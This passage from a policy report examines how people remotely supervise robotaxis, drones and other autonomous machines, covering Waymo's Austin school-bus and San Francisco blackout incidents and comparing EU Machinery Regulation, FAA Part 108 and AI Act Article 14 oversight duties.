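A person is therefore in the loop for a question only if the car waits for the answer. For the rest of the driving, the person is out of the loop rather than on it, because nobody watches a car between requests. Waymo's cars send some questions as an extra check, even when their confidence is high enough to continue without help. But a car that misjudges something without detecting any uncertainty may send no question, like the simulated tunnel robot that turned back into a passage it had already explored.

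Agents cannot steer the cars. The closest they come to teleoperation is a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move off the road at 2 mph (3 km/h), with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

After a collision, an agent receives an alert, but Waymo designed its cars to pull over whether or not the agent confirms what happened. After the Cruise crash, Koopman proposed that a person should have to approve any further movement, which would rule this out. In at least one case, a Waymo car did stop in its lane at first, after it hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and later sent the car directions to the curb.

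### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Austin incident, though it is a preliminary summary that the agency may still revise.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and the two stop arms on its driver's side were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and wait.

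An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and the car behind it then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

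The car had stopped correctly by itself, and it set off again after a person gave it a wrong answer. On the published account, asking a person made the outcome worse, although the car might also have set off without an answer, as other Waymo cars had done at school buses the previous autumn.

The NTSB has not said what was on the agent's screen, how old the picture was or how long the agent took to reply. Senator Markey's office has asked whether a slow connection delivered an outdated picture and whether the agent had a U.S. driving licence. Both explanations seem unlikely. Waymo gives the typical delay between a car and its American centres as 150 milliseconds each way, and the bus stood there long enough for four cars to pass before the agent answered. A picture without the signals would probably have had to be several seconds old, which would suggest a frozen image rather than ordinary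 latency. The agent was in Michigan, and the agents whom Waymo allows to work on a foreign licence are in the Philippines.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so it is unclear which of the two the agent meant to deny by answering "No". The agent may also have seen other drivers passing the bus and assumed they were allowed to. Automation complacency is possible too, if most such questions have easy answers. The NTSB has not endorsed any of these explanations.

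### Why the car may have accepted the answer

Waymo says its cars can reject advice, and it has published a video of a car doing something close to that. An agent had proposed a path, but a cyclist was about to ride into it, so the car waited until the road was clear.

A car can use its own sensors to check a proposed path for obstacles, but it is harder for it to check an answer to a factual question. It is probably least able to reject advice on the questions for which it most needs a person. If the Austin car asked because its software could not tell whether the signals were active, it had little basis for overruling the agent. If the road ahead was clear, as it may well have been, driving on would not have looked like a collision risk. Waymo says in its letter that the car will refuse unsafe *path suggestions*, but the agent's "No" was not a path suggestion.

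Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that such advice can amount to driving. Waymo had described an agent's information as "just one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. The comparison goes a little far, since an agent cannot make a Waymo car hit something its sensors have detected, but in Austin the car did move off after a one-word reply.

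A car that waits unnecessarily behind or opposite a school bus usually loses a minute or so, whereas one that passes when it shouldn't could kill a child. Waymo could therefore require two agents to agree before a car passes anything that resembles a school bus, or have the car wait until the bus moves. Either rule would hold up traffic more often, though briefly, and impatient drivers might swerve around the waiting car.

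### The other school-bus incidents

Remote error does not explain the whole pattern, because Waymo had already found a software fault that involved no agent. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove off too early. The software had calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it prioritized moving out of the way over waiting. The fault appeared with an August 2025 software release. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it and finished updating its cars on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

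In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had counted came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so agents may have given wrong answers in other cases, or the software may still have been at fault.

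St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, someone has to see the violation happen. A city without such cameras could therefore have many violations that are never cited.

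Local information could also have kept the cars away from school buses. The school district knew when its buses were running and asked Waymo to stay off the roads during those hours, but Waymo refused. Koopman suggests that the company could instead have used online bus trackers to avoid the buses. Either measure would have reduced how often agents in Michigan had to answer questions about buses in Texas.

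The NTSB has also been investigating a Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). By early December, the agency had not published a final report or probable cause for the January incident. Koopman expected the report to take one to two years.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, as the law requires of human drivers. However, the cars sometimes send a request to a remote agent for confirmation before crossing.

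Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on already congested streets. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. They had worked during smaller power cuts, but the company had not adapted them to its larger fleet.

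Several outside experts first suspected that the power cut had knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off from their agents, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that the cars might instead be rejecting the agents' advice, or that Waymo might be managing its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account best supports poor queue management, although the company has not published the records that would settle the question. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

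The best figures are in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which was filed with the state regulator and includes numbers that Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. That is an average of about two stoppages per car, though some reports mistakenly describe the total as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to fetch it.

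Waymo told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's records list three. One car was in the way of crews arriving at the substation fire, and firefighters had to spend time moving it. Another blocked a unit on its way to a second fire. A third delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A city transit vehicle also waited 41 minutes behind a Waymo car. The agency believes its records miss many more cases because staff were too busy to write them down.

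### The hotline and the people who moved the cars

Waymo runs a telephone hotline for firefighters and dispatchers dealing with a stalled car, but that evening it was overloaded too. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Within minutes of the alarm at the second fire, the city messaged self-driving companies to avoid the area. Twenty-one minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get a car removed.

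The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m., because the suspension stopped new rides but didn't free the cars that were already stuck. The city had some warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

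At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the communication failures. The company said its roadside teams or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city said in its filing that first responders documented moving cars in at least four incidents. By either count, people on the street had to move cars that the remote agents could not. A deputy fire chief said at the hearing that firefighters sometimes reach an agent who then cannot move the car.

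The same thing happened in Austin the day before the hearing, when a Waymo car got stuck halfway through a U-turn near a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer scanned a code on the side of the car to contact Waymo, got in and drove it into a garage. The officer took about 30 seconds to get access and nearly another minute to switch off the software and move the car. The episode lasted less than three minutes, but the ambulance had taken another route. Remote supervision worked roughly as Waymo intended, but it still relied on a trained officer being there.

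The city wants Waymo to plan for larger emergencies, such as an earthquake. The fire and emergency departments asked it to feed their "avoid the area" messages directly into its software, so that the cars would get information from the scene without anyone waiting on hold. Waymo's representative could not commit to this at the hearing. The company also declined to say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity, according to a summary by the county's transportation authority, the SFCTA. A 2024 California law gave companies until July 2026 to staff a line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

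### Why an average workload misleads

Engineers estimate a supervisor's fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work before it needs a person, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

The division gives the number of other robots the person can help before the first one needs attention again, and adding one counts the first robot. Suppose each car sends one request an hour and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer. The fan-out is 60 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 121 cars. Waymo's published figures imply about 43 cars per agent on duty, so under these assumptions it would have more agents than it needs.

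The formula assumes that the cars ask for help one at a time. If all 121 asked at once, the last would wait an hour for an answer, even though the agent's average workload had not changed. A power cut makes many cars ask at once and shortens the time before each asks again. If each car needs help every four minutes, the fan-out falls to 4 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 9.

The table applies this to a fleet of 3,000 cars and 70 agents. The request rates and the 30 seconds per answer are invented, because Waymo does not publish them. On an ordinary evening, each car sends one request an hour. During the power cut, 1,000 cars in one city each send a request every four minutes.

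| Requests per minute | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 cars in the affected city | 17 | 250 |
| From 2,000 cars elsewhere | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 50 | 283 |
| Requests the agents can clear | 140 | 140 |
| Change in the queue | None | Grows by 143 |

On the ordinary evening, the agents are busy just over a third of the time. In the power cut, the queue passes 700 requests within five minutes. It would not keep growing at that speed, because a car already waiting does not send another request. If every car waits for its answer, the queue levels off with about 560 of the 1,000 cars stopped at any moment, each for about five minutes. If all cities share the same agents, about 160 cars elsewhere would also be waiting, at junctions where the signals still work.

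The real figures could be better or worse. Many cars that request help resolve the problem without an answer, and Waymo says it can bring in more agents when demand rises. But some of the 70 agents specialise in collisions and calls from the police, and agents may answer only the types of question they are certified for. The figure of 70 is also from February 2026, not the evening of the power cut. The fleet has grown since then. NHTSA's inquiry covers 2,895 cars, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, which implies a fleet of about 3,900.

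### What a robot does while it waits

A queue does much less harm if the robots can do something useful while they wait. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) had volunteers supervise 200 simulated searchers looking for five missing people. The searchers sent back objects they found, and the volunteer decided which belonged to the missing people. Half of the trials had 400 irrelevant objects instead of 200.

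When volunteers and searchers shared control, objects waited about four times as long for a decision. Volunteers still did not find significantly fewer missing people, because the searchers kept covering ground while the queue grew. With only 12 volunteers, the experiment could have missed a modest loss, but the explanation is convincing. It also shows why a robotaxi is a hard case. A car waiting at a junction makes no progress and holds up everyone behind it, including any ambulance.

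Smith doubts that stopping in a traffic lane should count as a safe stop if a human driver would not have stopped there. Photographs from San Francisco show some Waymo cars blocking others. If agents answered requests in the order they arrived, they could clear a car to move while the one blocking it was still waiting for help. Agents need to see which cars are blocking others, and a system that treats every request separately may not show this.

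Hiring enough agents to prevent such a backlog would mean paying hundreds of people who would be idle on almost all other evenings. Most of the requests in San Francisco were about the same problem, so it makes more sense to answer once for all the cars. Waymo has taken a step towards this by sending cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests. This should shorten the queue considerably, but it also removes a human check at many junctions. A mistake in the shared information would affect every car that received it, whereas the agent's mistake in Austin affected one.

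### What the companies told the Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies that run self-driving cars or trucks. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, compares their answers, including some the companies gave in follow-up correspondence.

| Company | One-way latency | Where the remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? |
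|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms from U.S. centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | United States | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Nevada | No |
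| Nuro | 200 ms | United States | No |
| Aurora (trucks) | Not disclosed | Texas and Pennsylvania | No |

The office argues that these differences expose serious risks, because there is no federal limit and each company sets its own. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance.

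The companies reply that latency matters much less when the vehicle drives itself. Zoox says its car would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with what its sensors detected. Aurora says a truck that gets no reply makes a safe stop by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway. Tesla is the exception because its staff can take direct control for short distances, and a delay then affects steering and braking. Tesla limits this to low speeds and requires the car to be stopped before staff take over.

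For the other companies, the replies make a persuasive case that network delay matters little. The delay differs by a tenth of a second between Waymo's American and overseas centres, while an agent needs seconds to look at a picture and respond. In San Francisco, cars stood still for minutes. The total time from a car's request to a person's answer, including time in the queue, is a more useful figure. Markey asked for the average and the worst case. Waymo described the average as "a matter of seconds" and did not give the worst.

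Staffing drew the sharpest criticism. Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents overseas, and about half of its agents work in the Philippines. They need a driving licence valid there, but not an American one. The office considers this an unprecedented safety risk because the rules of the road differ. Waymo says it trains these agents in local American road rules, retrains every agent every six months and reserves emergencies for a team in the United States. Neither side offered data on whether agents abroad make more mistakes, and the one wrong answer the NTSB has documented came from an agent in Michigan.

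All seven companies declined to say how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo argued that the number of requests means little, because the cars resolve the vast majority before an agent replies, and that competitors could learn from the figure. The first argument is reasonable, but Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led a person to change the vehicle's plan. That figure would have dealt with the objection, and Waymo withheld it too. Motional came closest to answering. It said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but it did not say how many interactions there were.

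No company published how often its agents are wrong, either. Waymo says that it measures agents on correctness and speed, immediately withdraws an agent's certificate after a mistake and requires retraining. In 2025, the testing organisation TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. None of this gives an error rate, and even a low one could matter. If agents answered 50 requests a minute, a figure invented for illustration, they would answer 72,000 a day. If one in a thousand of those answers were wrong, cars would receive 72 wrong answers a day. Most would be harmless, and the cars might reject some of the rest.

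Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said there were none. Waymo withheld the information as confidential in a reply dated five weeks after its car passed the bus in Austin. The company may not have counted that incident as a near miss, since nobody was hit. The NTSB published the remote agent's answer two weeks after Waymo's reply.

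## How machinery, drone and AI rules define the supervisor's job

American robotaxi companies set their own limits on how quickly remote staff must respond when a car needs help, which is why some critics want federal rules for remote assistance. For other robots, lawmakers have begun to define what a supervisor must be able to see and do. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), covers machines that travel and work by themselves, such as driverless tractors. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a drone rule, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), usually called Part 108, that would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes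 as high-risk.

Suppose a storm has damaged a rural power line. A drone flies along the line by itself and photographs it, while a supervisor follows the flight from a control room 200 kilometres away. Below the drone, a repair crew is about to tighten a cable that has sagged to the ground. Tightening it will raise it several metres into the drone's path. The crew has also learned that a farmer's generator is feeding current into a stretch of line that the company's map shows as dead. The supervisor can't learn about either danger from the drone's pictures.

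| | Machinery Regulation | Part 108, as proposed | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve the robot's actions? | No | Not each manoeuvre | Only before acting on a remote biometric identification |
| What must the supervisor be able to see? | The machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device | Not the drone itself | Enough to understand the system and notice when it goes wrong |
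| What may the supervisor command? | Stop, start, or move to a safe position | Simplified commands to an automated drone | Override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
| How many robots per person? | No set limit | Depends on the FAA's approval | No set limit |
| Must anyone be on site? | No | No | No |

### Limited orders under the Machinery Regulation

Lawmakers wrote the EU's 2006 machinery directive for mobile machines with a driver or operator. The later Machinery Regulation adds a supervisor, who oversees a machine in autonomous mode through a "supervisory function". It defines this function as "remote non permanent surveillance" using a device that receives information or alerts and can give "limited orders". This is human-on-the-loop supervision in which the supervisor need not watch constantly, but the machine "shall not be able to operate" when the supervisory function is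 inactive.

The requirement applies only "where relevant", which leaves manufacturers some room to argue that a machine needs no supervisor. CEMA, which represents European farm machinery makers, describes the supervisor's role as a possibility.

The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, so it could not include the waypoints that CSIRO's operators set. Anyone who wants to steer the machine remotely must act as its driver, a separate role with its own rules on visibility. The restriction prevents a remote supervisor from ordering the machine into a place they have misjudged. It also means that a supervisor who receives good advice from the scene can use it to halt the machine but not to reroute it.

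Even these commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, "directly or indirectly", and the machine's protective devices are operational. This condition is sensible for starting the machine, but read literally it also covers stopping, so a supervisor whose picture froze would lose the stop command just when it might be needed. Lawmakers presumably did not intend this. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by making the machine stop safely whenever the picture or the connection fails, which also seems the natural way to meet the rule about an inactive supervisory function.

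The regulation doesn't directly limit how many machines one person can supervise. But it requires the supervisor to have information that gives "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and nobody can follow many complete views at once. It is unclear whether a wall of thirty small pictures would meet this requirement.

The regulation relies less on the supervisor's attention than Uber did in Tempe. An autonomous machine must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a danger, and some machines must do both. Its control system must also carry out the safety functions by itself, even while following a supervisor's order. So if a supervisor presses start without noticing a worker in front of the machine, the machine should not injure that worker. The machine must alert the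 supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention, but it can do this only if it detects them.

### The power line and the machinery rules

A drone inspecting the power line would fall largely outside these rules, because the regulation excludes means of transport by air and leaves aeronautical products to aviation law where that law already covers the same hazards. A tracked robot inspecting the line from the ground would be more clearly covered.

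The machine's sensors would have to detect the repair crew, which should keep it from running anyone over. If it carried a tall mast, the manufacturer would also have to guard against contact with "energised" overhead lines. But the map shows the stretch of line next to the farm as dead, and the crew knows it is live. The supervisory function sends information from the machine to the supervisor, and the regulation does not require any channel from the crew. The manufacturer's instructions must describe the intended working areas and danger zones, but the manufacturer wrote those instructions long before the storm.

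Other EU law could help a warning reach the supervisor. A 1989 directive on safety at work requires employers who share a workplace to coordinate and tell each other about risks. If one firm repairs the line and another operates the robot, the first should warn the second about the generator. But the duty falls on the employers, and no rule ensures that the warning reaches the supervisor's screen before the robot does something dangerous.

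The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It does not cover road vehicles, machines specially designed for military or police purposes, or machines for nuclear installations where compliance might undermine nuclear safety. It could therefore cover a fire brigade's ground robot but not an identical one specially designed for the police.

### A company instead of a pilot

Under Part 107, the FAA's existing rule for small drones, a certified remote pilot must normally keep the drone within sight and may fly only one at a time. Operators need a waiver to exceed either limit. The individual pilot is responsible even when flying for a company, so waivers have to be in one person's name (DroneLife, 2025).

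Part 108 would move the responsibility to the company. The FAA's fact sheet describes two positions for companies that need a full certificate. An operations supervisor would answer for the overall safety and security of the company's flights, and a flight coordinator would oversee individual flights. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The law firm Crowell & Moring says flight coordinators would be required only "as needed".

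The title "operations supervisor" is therefore misleading, because the job is closer to that of an airline's head of operations than to that of the person watching the screen. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes cases in which one supervisor could be in charge of a whole fleet of automated drones with only broad organisational control. Nobody is in the loop for any single manoeuvre in such a fleet, and perhaps nobody is on the loop either. In other cases, it says, the FAA's proposal would still limit a supervisor to monitoring one drone at a time.

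The FAA would decide case by case whether to approve proposals to fly several drones at once, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The agency also wants to require a certificate for larger fleets, with a more thorough review than a permit involves. But fleets of the same size can differ in fan-out, the number of drones each person supervises. A company with twelve drones could assign a coordinator to each or one coordinator to all twelve, and the second arrangement would need far more scrutiny.

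Some pilots object to losing their role. DroneXL quotes the proposal's reasoning that a pilot has less to do as drones become more autonomous. A DroneXL (2025) counterproposal would create a separate track for low-risk flights, with a certified pilot "in the loop" and without the simplified controls the FAA envisions. It would cover drones that a pilot flies by hand and drones that follow a simple programmed route, although on a programmed route the pilot would be on the loop rather than in it.

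Drone U, a company that trains drone pilots, asks the FAA in *Part 108* to preserve manual override for when conditions deteriorate. The request is reasonable, although the company has an interest in keeping pilots necessary. MARBLE's supervisor got a robot through fog only by steering it by hand. A drone is harder to rescue this way than a ground robot because it cannot stand still while the operator works out where it is, and latency makes flying close to cables risky.

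### Inspection and emergency flights under Part 108

Companies could apply for permits, which are quicker to get, in eight categories of lower-risk flying. Inspection work fits best under aerial surveying, and flights for fire or police departments under "civic interest", which covers government functions. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rule could transform both kinds of work by removing the need for a waiver in each case. Inspecting a power line that runs for many miles is slow when the pilot must keep the drone in sight.

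The lower-risk category seems right for a flight along an undamaged line across empty fields. After a storm, the same flight has people working underneath it and cables that move, so the type of work is a poor guide to the risk.

The crew may also be expecting a helicopter with equipment. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to the drone, although not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. A helicopter pilot may not see a small drone against trees in time. The crew knows when the helicopter is due, but the two roles, as the FAA and the trade press describe them, do not include gathering such information from people on the ground. A careful flight coordinator might telephone the crew before take-off, and the company could make this a rule, but the crew would then depend on the company's good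 practice.

The final rule may differ from the proposal. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on who must give way and on how aircraft make their positions known. The agency sent its final version to the government's regulatory review office on 10 July without making the contents public, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the office was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

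### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to the people who oversee a high-risk AI system, whether or not the system controls a robot. Its makers must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
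- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The Act calls over-reliance "automation bias", which overlaps with automation complacency. Laws rarely name this problem, but being aware of it may not help much, because even experts become complacent. A manufacturer may partly meet the duty by putting a warning in the manual and the training course, without changing how anyone behaves at the end of a long shift. Occasional test alarms or shorter shifts would probably do more, but Article 14 does not require either.

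Article 14 requires humans in the loop in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two qualified people must each verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. In all other cases, the manufacturer and the user can choose between approval and monitoring.

### Few robots and a later start

Article 14 will apply directly to few of the robots in these cases. The Act divides products that already have their own safety laws into two lists. Article 14 applies directly to high-risk AI in products on the first list, which includes medical devices. For products on the second list, which includes cars and drones, lawmakers only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules.

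In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from the first list to the second. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, reports that the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The change spares manufacturers from following two overlapping laws. But until the Commission writes the new requirements, nobody knows how much of Article 14 they will include, and the machinery rules on supervision have no equivalent of the warning about over-reliance.

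The Omnibus also delayed Article 14. It will now apply to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said this was partly because technical standards were late. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

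Article 14 would therefore not directly govern the flight of the power-line drone, but it might govern software that reads the photographs. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity. A program that tells the grid company whether a line is safe to switch back on could well count as one, while a program that only sorts pictures to save time probably would not.

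The engineer who checks that program's advice would then have to be able to understand its limits and reject its conclusions. But a live cable looks the same as a dead one in a photograph, so the engineer has no reason to reject "safe to work on" for the stretch by the farm. Article 14 covers what overseers know about the system but doesn't require anyone to tell them about the site, so here too the crew's news about the generator may not reach the engineer.

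### Whether a duty to oversee can do harm

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in a 2022 article that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and found that they relied on people to catch the algorithms' mistakes. The research Green reviewed suggested that people are generally bad at this, both deferring to wrong advice and overriding correct advice. A requirement that does not work can still reassure the public, so an agency may adopt a flawed system it could not otherwise have defended. If the system then causes harm, the blame tends to fall on the employee who was supposed to check it.

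Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then get to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

Uber's test programme fits the first part of this argument well, since the company switched off the car's own emergency braking and the operator took the blame. But Green's evidence comes mostly from decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Supervisors of robots can sometimes measurably improve results, as CSIRO's operators did. The argument therefore justifies asking for measurements of how well supervision works before anyone relies on it, but not abandoning supervision altogether.

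Green's objection is weakest against the Machinery Regulation, which requires the machine to keep people safe even if the supervisor is not looking. Part 108 does not present one person as the safeguard and holds the company responsible, which should at least make it harder to blame a single employee. The objection is strongest against Article 14, because a company could provide the training, the warning and the stop button without ever finding out whether its overseers notice errors.

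### The case for flexible duties

Regulators have good reasons not to be more precise. The FAA calls its proposal "performance-based", meaning it sets the result a company must achieve but not the method. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, welcomes this approach as a way to make long-distance flights routine. A limit of, say, five drones per person could be too strict over empty farmland and too lax near a repair crew. It would also become outdated quickly as drones improved.

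Like the Pentagon's weapons policy, Article 14 sets no figures. It ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The EU's delays support this caution, since exact figures about fast-changing machines could be outdated by the time the law takes effect.

However, a regulator can be flexible about methods and still require strong evidence. It could let a drone company choose how many drones each supervisor oversees, then require a trial in which hazards appear without warning and observers record how many the supervisors stop in time. Ship classification societies already apply a similar principle to surveys done by robots. The main drawback is cost, because a convincing trial needs many flights and small operators could struggle to pay for them.

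A trial could also test communication from the crew to the supervisor. Someone on the ground would report that a cable was about to move, and observers would time how long the drone took to back away. A simple rule could require that the crew have a telephone number or radio channel for reaching the supervisor before the flight begins, and that the supervisor halt the drone when the crew asks.

The channel would need enough staff to keep callers from waiting on hold, as San Francisco's dispatchers did when they called Waymo. California's 30-second limit for driverless-car companies shows that lawmakers can define such a duty precisely, but even 30 seconds might be too long for a repair crew if the cable is already rising.
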